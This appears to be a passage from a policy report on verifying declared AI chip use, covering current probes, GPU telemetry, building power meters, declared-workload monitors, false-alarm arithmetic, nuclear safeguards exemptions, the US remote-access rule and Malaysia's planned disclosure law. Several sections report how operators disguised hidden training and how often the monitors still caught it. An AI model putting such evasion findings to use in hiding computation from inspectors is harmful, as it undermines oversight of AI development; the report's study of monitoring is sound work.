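The logs have the most detail and are the easiest to falsify. They are also the most sensitive, for the same reason as chip-hour records at a nuclear weapons laboratory. An inspector could test a log against the other three kinds of evidence. If the log shows group B serving users all night but the current in its cables looks like training, either the log or the interpretation of the current is wrong.

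A probe on the power cable gives the inspector a signal that doesn't pass through the operator's software, but that signal may reveal more than she needs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from running chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text, so an AI company would have good reason to ask who keeps the recordings.

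### Current at the chip

In an experiment published in September, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a flexible coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, which let them sense the changing current without cutting a wire. They recorded the current 10 million times per second, in five-second traces.

The 930 traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads. The researchers recorded each model running inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. For each trace they calculated 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread over different frequencies. They used these numbers to train two random forests, which are programs in which many decision trees vote on the answer. The first classified workloads as AI or non-AI, and the second classified AI workloads as training or inference.

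The forests correctly classified 97 percent of traces from models that were not in their training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

Training is recognizable because each step has three phases, while inference has only the first. In the forward pass the chip computes the model's output, in the backward pass it works out how each weight should change, and in the optimizer update it changes the weights. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip draws less current for a moment.

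Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways and recorded 680 more traces. For three of the four, the classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training even though it had no examples of that disguise. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule for that case. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the models the researchers timed.

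The 97 percent figure applies to an easier problem than the one in the example hall. The non-AI workloads were small test programs that sort numbers, copy memory or multiply matrices, and included no rendering, mining or complete simulations. The inference traces covered only prompt processing, so the classifier was never tested on chips generating answers, which is much of group B's work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings from the same type of GPU running a much smaller model. The version trained to catch disguises labelled every recording of honest prompt reading as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4 percent of those recordings, but it missed one of three hidden training runs entirely. An inspector could not have predicted from either classifier which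 mistake to expect.

Confidentiality may be easier to protect with a probe that takes fewer than 10 million samples per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 percent. An agreement could therefore require a slow probe, although the researchers did not measure how much less information it would leak.

### Counters inside the chip

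Nvidia's GPUs already report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such counters once per second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs include non-AI work that a mixed data center might host, with 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, and 36 of rendering or video processing.

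A classifier judged whether a chip was training from 30 seconds of readings at a time, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguises to catch when the classifier had no examples of them.

A classifier also needs examples from the right kinds of chip. When Rahman and Tajdari trained one on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4 percent of the time. But classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-center chips. An authority would have to build a library of recordings before it could monitor a hall with several kinds of accelerator.

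The counters need no extra equipment and contain no weights, training text or prompts, but their readings reach the inspector through software. This matters little when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls only its own programs. If the authority is monitoring the owner of the machines, the owner could send it false readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chip would have to protect the counters from tampering and sign the readings before sending them, and that the monitoring program would need similar protection. They leave the design of that hardware as an open problem.

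### Power at the building

One meter on a building's power supply would be far less trouble than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether such a meter could reveal a large training run.

The chips in such a run compute together, then draw about 30 percent less power while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats roughly once per second. The 1,024 H100s in group A can draw about 717 kilowatts, so their demand would drop by around 215 kilowatts in each cycle. Chips that serve users don't share a cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

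Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center because they had no recordings from a real one. One large job, either training or inference, used 90 percent of the AI power, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The task was to tell whether the large job was training or inference. They searched for the rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a frequency as it drifts. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of five-minute recordings in which the large job was inference, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training.

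The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would smooth the rhythm away. (Power data also serve as a check in Malaysia's measures, which the next section covers.)

Only one of eight ways to disguise the rhythm hid a large share of the recordings. With the most effective version of that method, 87 percent of runs still raised an alarm within a day, and in a small experiment the operator needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

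Honest work that resembles training is a greater difficulty for a mixed hall. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model:

- a full training calculation that throws away its result
- a program that calculates changes to the weights but never applies them
- a non-AI program with a training-like cycle
- the regular cycling of a chip's own power controller
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves

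Three classifiers each labelled all five loads as training in at least 97 percent of cases. A better classifier could not fix this for a load whose power use is identical to that of training. The third load is the most worrying for the example hall because a physics simulation such as group C's also alternates between computing and exchanging data, so the meter might raise an alarm over honest research.

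The fourth load has a real counterpart in the Nvidia A100's power controller, which Kimpson and colleagues found cycles 0.31 to 0.45 times per second when the chip's load varies. Group A in the earlier example takes about 2.6 seconds per training step, or 0.38 steps per second, which falls inside that range. Across a large cluster, the controllers should drift out of step, making their combined signal fainter than the training signal, but Kimpson and colleagues did not measure this on a real cluster.

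Group A in the example hall is openly training, so a single meter would pick up its power pattern every day. The inspector would have to separate any hidden run in group B from that pattern and judge how large that run was. Total energy use would not settle this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that energy measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. Separate meters for groups A, B and C would help if the groups have separate power feeds. The meters would also have to sit between the chips and any batteries that smooth the load.

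### Comparing the work with the declaration

An inspector can ask whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, instead of whether it is training. Kimpson tested this approach in November by recording 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. He trained a program only on recordings of that work, so that it would flag anything unusual.

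The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran it as a continuous monitor over recordings from a separate day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training that he had hidden in the declared work, some only five seconds long. Half of the alarms that began during an episode came within 3 seconds of its first training step.

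This method needs no examples of cheating, but it does need a complete and honest record of everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left idle time out of the record, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. But if the record contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms.

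Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the original recordings and later test the monitor with work they know to be training. In one case, a monitor that had failed flagged only 0.17 percent of such a test, while a working monitor flagged 100 percent. A monitor can still pass an easily recognized test and miss a better-hidden training run.

The method suits group B better than groups C and D. A company that serves one model does much the same work every day. A research center's users constantly write new programs, and each would look like undeclared work until an inspector recorded it. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. Those alarms were correct under the method's rule, but inspectors at a university computing hall would have to check many of them.

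Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but is not a finding that a state has cheated. An alarm may only mean that the operator has installed a new version of its software.

### What a 3 percent error rate means

The effect of a 3 percent error rate depends on how many honest chips the authority checks. Groups B, C and D contain 1,024 chips that the operator declares as doing something other than training. Suppose the authority checks each chip once a day, for 30 seconds, with a classifier as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's. Their classifier suits this example better because its 3.06 percent is a false-alarm rate, while Gargiulo and Kulp's 3 percent covers all errors, including missed training.

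Even if the operator is honest, the authority gets about 0.0306 × 1,024 = 31 false alarms a day, or more than 11,000 a year. If one eight-chip server in group B is secretly training, the authority gets about 39 alarms that day, of which 8 are real.

The share of alarms that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of chips that are secretly training, d is the share of training the classifier catches and f is the false-alarm rate. For the hall, p is 8 / 1,024, and the result is about 20 percent. For a country with 100,000 chips declared as not training, of which 100 are training, it is about 3 percent. Inspectors there would face some 3,160 alarms a day, of which 99 would be real.

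Repeating the check would help if the errors were random. Two false alarms in a row would happen 0.0306² of the time, or about once a day among the hall's 1,024 chips. The authority could also look for many alarms at once, since a large training run uses many chips. Among 64 correctly declared chips, random errors would produce ten or more alarms only about once in 40,000 checks of the group.

But many errors are not random. A simulation that resembles training will still resemble it an hour later, and if group C's 256 chips all run the same program, they may all raise an alarm together. Kimpson found an error of this kind when a published classifier flagged every recording of honest prompt reading. To correct such an error, the authority would have to learn what the program does and add it to the examples of permitted work.

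The authority could also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. To get only one false alarm a week from 1,024 daily checks, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.014 percent, about 220 times lower than 3.06 percent. Proving that a classifier was that good would take about 21,500 honest checks in a row without a false alarm, but Gargiulo and Kulp's data contain only 420 traces of work other than training.

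Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms unless the authority combines the results. A building meter that raises a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute recordings would raise about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from successive recordings and raised an alarm only when the total was high enough. This produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work, while judging each recording separately would have produced about 5,800.

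Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which would come to almost 2,800 a day for 1,024 chips. That estimate is very rough because the chip was generating text for only 29 minutes and was idle the rest of the time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 29 minutes, but so short a test can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 per hour.

### What the experiments leave out

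None of these four studies monitored a working data center. Kimpson's study and the one by Gargiulo and Kulp each used one H200, Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs at a time, and the building study was a simulation. Kimpson's model had about 1/400 as many weights as the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples.

The four studies used physical chips only from Nvidia, and the H100 was the only accelerator from the example hall included. An inspector would have no tested method for group C's MI300As, group D's L40S cards or group E's RTX 3090s. Rahman and Tajdari's counters come from Nvidia's software library, so the same method would need different readings on AMD's chips.

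The recordings were also short. Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 traces total 78 minutes, and Rahman and Tajdari's recordings total about 117 hours of GPU time. Training a large model can take months, during which the operator updates software, replaces parts and changes its mix of customers. Kimpson found problems even across days, when a reference built from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. References recorded over several days did much better.

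A field trial in a hall like the example would also have to show whether it is practical to monitor the current of every chip in groups B to D. That would take 1,024 probes, each of which someone would have to install, protect from tampering and maintain.

### Reading a model number instead

Under a performance test, an inspector can classify a chip in group B by reading its model number and finding "H100" on the authority's list. She doesn't need to record the chip's work, so the operator's customers and research stay private. Labels can be faked, as in the Super Micro case, so she should also test a few of the chips. The false-alarm rate is close to zero, because an honest operator's RTX 3090 will not be mistaken for an H100.

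The four tests also differ in how long the inspector's answer remains true.

| Test | What the inspector checks | When the answer can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Model number and datasheet | When the operator replaces the chip |
| Links | Network ports, cables and switches | When a technician moves the cables |
| Cluster size | Number of chips within the agreed boundary | When chips arrive or leave, or the boundary changes |
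| Use | Current, power, counters or logs | When the next job starts |

Suppose group B trains a model for 18 percent of each day, the share of time that DeepSeek's published serving pattern would leave free. An inspector with a perfect classifier who arrives at a random moment has an 18 percent chance of catching the training. She would need about 15 such visits for a 95 percent chance, but only one to establish that group B consists of H100s. The odds of catching the training also assume that the operator can't stop it while she is at the gate.

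## How have existing rules exempted small quantities and particular uses?

Someone drafting a declaration may want to leave out small clusters or chips that do harmless work, and other rules have made similar exemptions. Nuclear inspectors have exempted small amounts of uranium and plutonium, and certain uses of them, since the 1970s. The US rule on remote access to AI chips, in force since November 19, 2026, exempts small amounts of computing and one kind of use. In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister described a disclosure law that would cover only some GPUs.

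### Where nuclear accounting starts

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the model for their safeguards agreements.

The model agreement does not cover mines or ore processing. Under paragraph 34, uranium becomes fully accountable when it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before that point, a state only has to report the quantity and composition of uranium it imports, or exports to a state without nuclear weapons, unless the purpose is specifically non-nuclear.

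A chip rule on this model would start with the finished chip. It would cover unpackaged silicon and loose memory stacks only when they crossed a border. An H100 would be counted once it left the packaging plant, before anyone knew which data hall it would be installed in or what it would run.

The wording describes what the material is fit for, so the IAEA could change where full accounting starts without amending the text. For decades, full accounting started at the output of conversion plants, which turn uranium concentrate into the compounds that fuel and enrichment plants need. In 2003, the IAEA moved the starting point to an earlier stage of conversion, where the uranium was already pure enough to meet that description.

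### Exemption by use

Uranium has ordinary industrial uses, such as the alloys and ceramics mentioned in paragraph 13. Safeguards on such material end permanently only if the state and the IAEA agree that it cannot practicably be recovered. If it can be, the state can request an exemption under paragraph 36, and the IAEA can apply safeguards again later.

Paragraph 36 also allows exemptions for gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium in the sensing parts of instruments, and for plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238. That isotope powers spacecraft and gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb.

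The nuclear standard of recoverability is also useful for the example hall. Group F's Bitcoin machines cannot be converted to AI, so they are like uranium locked in a ceramic. The MI300As in group C can be switched to AI by loading different software, so under the nuclear standard the operator could at most ask for a revocable exemption for them. There would be a stronger case for permanently removing a chip from the accounts if its maker had irreversibly disabled its matrix circuits.

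The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* lets the government request exemptions on nearly the same three grounds, but it also requires the exempt amounts to stay within the quantity limits in the US agreement with the IAEA. A declaration could similarly exempt simulation chips up to, say, 100 H100-equivalents per country. Group C, at about 254 H100-equivalents, would exceed that limit by itself.

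Paragraph 14 of the model agreement also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of that material, but the IAEA does not approve the military activity or see classified information about it. This is close to the concession suggested earlier for weapons laboratories, which would declare the number and model of the chips in supercomputers such as El Capitan but keep the workloads secret.

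### Exemption by quantity

Paragraph 37 lets a state have small amounts exempted on request, whatever their use. The limits apply to the state as a whole.

| Material | Most that a state may have exempt at one time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together | 1 kilogram, weighted by enrichment |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5 percent uranium-235 | 10 metric tons |
| Depleted uranium at or below 0.5 percent | 20 metric tons |
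| Thorium | 20 metric tons |

The one-kilogram limit adds up materials of different quality on one scale, much as TPP does for chips. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. Both formulas multiply the weight by 0.2 at 20 percent, so there is no jump to exploit. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent counts at 5 × 0.04² = 0.008 of its weight, so a state could exempt up to 125 kilograms of it.

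The IAEA assumes that a first bomb would take about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so the one-kilogram exemption is an eighth of a bomb's worth. If a compute agreement defined its equivalent of a bomb's worth as the number of chips that could complete 10^24 operations (the level the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban) in one year, that would be 64 H100s at half utilization. An eighth of that is one eight-chip server for a whole country, which a single university department would use up.

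A national limit is still worth copying at a more generous level, because it stops operators from avoiding declaration by splitting up their chips. In the earlier example, the operator of group A escaped a 16-chip threshold by dividing 1,024 H100s into 64 separate clusters. If the country could exempt only 1,000 H100-equivalents in total, those clusters would exceed the limit even if nobody else used any of it. The drawback is that someone in the government would have to hand out the allowance and keep a running total.

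The nuclear limits can also be raised but not lowered, since paragraph 37 only allows the IAEA's board to set greater amounts. This makes sense for plutonium, because the quantity needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics. Compute rules need a way to lower limits, because the same ability takes fewer operations as algorithms improve. A national allowance would have to shrink each year, just as a cluster threshold would.

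### Exempt material stays on record

A state records each exemption of uranium in its accounts as a decrease in inventory. It records the material's return to safeguards, which the IAEA calls "de-exemption", as an increase. States that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement from 1997, must tell the IAEA the amounts, uses and locations of material exempted by quantity.

From the 1970s, the IAEA let states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility sign a protocol that suspended most of its accounting and inspection rules. These states did not have to submit an initial inventory, so the IAEA had no good way to check that they still qualified. In 2005 its board called this a weakness in the system and changed the standard protocol to require an initial report and allow inspections.

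A chip agreement that excludes clusters below a threshold would have the same flaw. The authority would never receive a list from an owner of 16 H100s, and would not find out if the owner's total grew to 40. Requiring each small owner to file a one-time report, and to update it when the total changes, would be a very small burden.

### When exempt and declared chips share a hall

Under paragraph 38, safeguards must apply again if exempt material "is to be processed or stored together with" safeguarded material. This is because once an operator mixes exempt and safeguarded uranium in a tank, nobody can tell the two apart. An inspector who compares what went in with what came out could then attribute a shortage to the exempt part.

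If a chip agreement copied the words about storage, any declared accelerator would make every exempt accelerator in its hall declarable. An exemption for the gaming cards in group E would lapse because group A's H100s are in the same building, and the operator would have to declare all 3,048 accelerators. Group B would lose an exemption for inference for the same reason. Exemptions would survive only in halls that held nothing declarable, so operators would have a reason to separate their machines. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for states to try to do this.

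The words about processing would have a narrower effect. Group E's cards could stay off the list until the operator used them in a job with declared chips. That would fit the purpose of a training cap, but the authority would need to know about the job, and inspectors have no proven way to detect such use.

The comparison with nuclear material breaks down in several places:

- Chips have serial numbers, so they keep their identity when they stand side by side, and an inspector can still count the declared ones. The remaining danger is substitution, since an operator could fill the gaps left by missing H100s with exempt ones and fake their labels.
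- Uranium has to be in one place to be mixed, whereas chips in different cities can train one model. A storage rule would miss them, so a compute version of paragraph 38 would have to cover chips that work on the same run wherever they are.
- Moving uranium takes preparation that an inspector may notice. Group B can load a model's weights in seconds and join group A's run the same night. A rule could demand notice beforehand, but a late notice would leave no physical trace.
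- Material is a stock, while chips produce more computing every day. A kilogram of exempt plutonium is still a kilogram after eight years. In that time, one exempt server of eight H100s could complete 10^24 operations at half of peak speed.

An exemption for a small number of chips allows a large amount of computing if it lasts long enough. A compute agreement therefore needs to limit how long exemptions last, which the nuclear rules do not need to do.

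### The US rule on remote access

The US rule responds to a different problem. Since 2022 Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American chips legally, but many rented time on them in other countries. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips in the same period.

Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a license to ship listed chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule covers items in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" servers, software and technology, but not loose high-bandwidth memory.

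The rule combines three of the tests described so far and adds one about the customer's nationality. The score determines which chips count, and the sum over one data center or several linked ones determines whether there are enough of them. How customers use the chips matters only for one exemption. According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them.

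The rule also covers indirect customers. If a company in Singapore rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or provides models to one, the rule treats the computing as supplied for the Chinese company. To show it did not know of such use, a chip seller must obtain the data center's checks on its customers and their owners. If the data center refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew.

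The license requirement can also apply after a chip is sold. According to National Law Review, if a data center abroad starts to supply more than the limit to restricted customers, that change counts as a transfer and needs a license from BIS, even for chips installed earlier. This is the closest equivalent in the US rule to paragraph 38, since chips that did not need a license come under the requirement when their use changes. But the seller checks its customer at the time of the sale, after which the duty falls mainly on the data center, and the rule does not provide for on-site inspections.

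BIS's power to do this is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers. A treaty or national law on declarations would avoid this difficulty because it could give the authority the power directly.

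### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts to show a user, because in its view they do not pose the same threat to national security as other AI.

According to Holland & Knight, the definition covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for choosing or ordering commercial offerings, and the tool must base its choices on what users have done or bought, or on the features of the items. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, nor does one that incorporates a model able to do so. The supplier must also report to BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks the supplier made.

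Because of the word "exclusively", chips that change jobs can lose the exemption. If group B ran a Chinese retailer's recommendations for 23 hours a day and the retailer's chatbot for one, the exemption would no longer cover it. Newer recommender designs make the boundary harder to apply. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou published OneRec, a recommender built like a language model, which generates a sequence of codes that identify existing videos. Its output arguably contains no new content. If the same system also wrote a sentence telling users why they might like a video, it would fall outside the exemption.

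An outsider would struggle to check whether chips qualify for a use-based exemption. Gargiulo and Kulp's AI recordings all came from language models, so it is unknown how their classifier would label a recommender. Their method recognizes training by its pattern of forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, and training a recommender involves the same steps. BIS relies on the supplier's report and on the threat of penalties.

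Law firms have found a contradiction in how the rule treats existing recommender customers. The binding text exempts recommenders and requires the report, and the summary at the start of the explanatory preamble agrees. Elsewhere in the preamble, according to Katten, BIS states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

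The trouble may come from a neighboring provision, paragraph (b)(3) of the same section. Under it, data centers that already supplied computing above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license "or face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes it. The deadline is February 17, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The preamble's sentence reads as though someone had applied this transition period to recommenders too.

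US courts generally follow a regulation's text over its preamble when the text is clear, and that favors the exemption. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also treats the exemption as in force, subject to reporting. BIS is taking comments into January 2027 and could settle the question in a final rule. Until then, an operator with a large Chinese customer running recommender systems has to choose between filing a report and applying for a license that the text does not seem to require.

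### Groups A and B under the US rule

The table shows what the operator could supply from groups A and B if the example hall were outside the United States. It applies the limit to all restricted customers combined, which is the stricter reading.

| Who uses the chips | TPP supplied to or for restricted companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a model on group A | 16.2 million | License |
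| A Chinese company runs a chatbot on group B | 8.1 million | No license under this limit |
| The same company also rents 247 of group A's chips | 12.01 million | License |
| A Singaporean company trains a model on group A for a Chinese one | 16.2 million | License |
| A Chinese retailer uses A and B only for recommendations | 24.3 million | Report only, on the binding text |
| A French company trains its own model on A and B | None | No license |

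Groups A and B have identical hardware, and the rule treats them differently only because group A is larger and has a different customer. This is a sensible way to sort customers, but a declaration based on it would change with every new contract.

An older control catches some cases below the limit. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already required a license when a restricted company was the "primary" remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute. In a small data center with only group B, a Chinese company renting 257 of the 512 H100s would exceed that share with about 4.1 million TPP, a third of the newer limit.

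The phrase "total compute" needs a unit. In the full example hall, group A is exactly half of the 2,048 listed chips, so a company that rented all of it would not exceed 50 percent by chip count. Measured in TPP, it would have 54 percent of the listed total, or 50.5 percent if the gaming cards also count.

The 12,000,000 limit is effectively a generous exemption for small quantities. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the limit, could do about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year at half utilization, twelve times what the draft treaty would allow in any training run. The limit applies to each data center or linked group, whereas paragraph 37 sets a total for the whole state. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,570, without any operator exceeding the limit. If the company trained one model across all ten, BIS might consider the sites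 linked, but each operator would see only its own part.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

The November rule also requires suppliers to get a US license to send listed chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters don't need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then report the shipments to BIS every month.

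Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export or transship US-origin AI chips. The permits cover only chips that leave the country, so they do not give the ministry an inventory of those that stay.

In November 2026 the trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On November 24 the minister said operators would need to declare only GPUs under US export control.

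That limit suits a government in Malaysia's position. BIS weighs a country's export controls when it decides on licenses, and it has warned of import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. A list of US-controlled GPUs would give American officials the information they are most likely to ask for. Malaysian officials could also use the US classification instead of writing their own, and owners of ordinary graphics cards would not have to file anything.

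The drawback is that a foreign agency would decide what Malaysia's register contains. The A800 and H800 became listed chips when BIS rewrote its thresholds in October 2023, so a Malaysian register tied to the US list would have left them out until then, however many were in the country. The category is also less clear than it sounds, as the example hall shows.

| Reading of "GPUs under US export control" | Groups declared | Chips | Aggregate TPP |
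|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in entry 3A090 | A to D | 2,048 | 29.8 million |
| The same, without chips that combine a GPU and a CPU | A, B and D | 1,792 | 25.8 million |
| Any GPU that needs a US license for some destination | A to E | 3,048 | 32.1 million |

Group E appears in the last row because US rules restrict the RTX 3090 for a few destinations, such as Iran, even though entry 3A090 doesn't cover the chip. The word "GPU" would also leave out Google's TPUs, which the US entry covers.

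Chinese chips are the most awkward case. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, about three quarters of an H100's. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, so they might count as controlled. But an operator who declared them on that basis would be reporting that it may have broken those rules.

### Estimating chips from electricity

Officials can make up for a narrow chip list by comparing a site's power consumption with the GPUs it declares. However, anyone else who sees the power figures can also estimate what chips the site has, information the operator would prefer to keep private.

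By a rough estimate, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling, so the hall's 6 megawatts would be enough for about 4,200 H100s. The operator would declare 2,048 chips. An official might mistake the difference for a hidden cluster of more than 2,000 H100s, though most of it comes from the Bitcoin machines in group F.

Newer hardware distorts the estimate in the other direction. To reach the US limit of 12,000,000 TPP, an operator needs 95 eight-chip H100 servers, which draw almost a megawatt. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks reach the limit while drawing about 0.6 megawatts. An official who assumed H100s when estimating TPP from power draw would underestimate the newer site's total by more than a third.

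Power measurements would not reveal a small omission. If the operator left 128 of group A's H100s off its list, those chips would account for less than 3 percent of the hall's power, and a change in the weather could hide that difference by altering the cooling load. Chips in storage use no electricity. But power draw does limit how many chips can be running, since a site that never draws more than 1 megawatt cannot be running more than about 700 H100s.

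Several choices would determine how much the Malaysian law reveals. If it covers only new imports, the example hall would declare nothing until its operator bought more GPUs. The minister's two statements also leave open whether there is a minimum size, how often operators must report, and who may see the results. Annual electricity totals would be enough to compare with declared GPUs but far too coarse to show how power use varies during a training run. The law would also have to specify whether a data center that rents space to other companies must report its tenants' GPUs, which it may never have seen.
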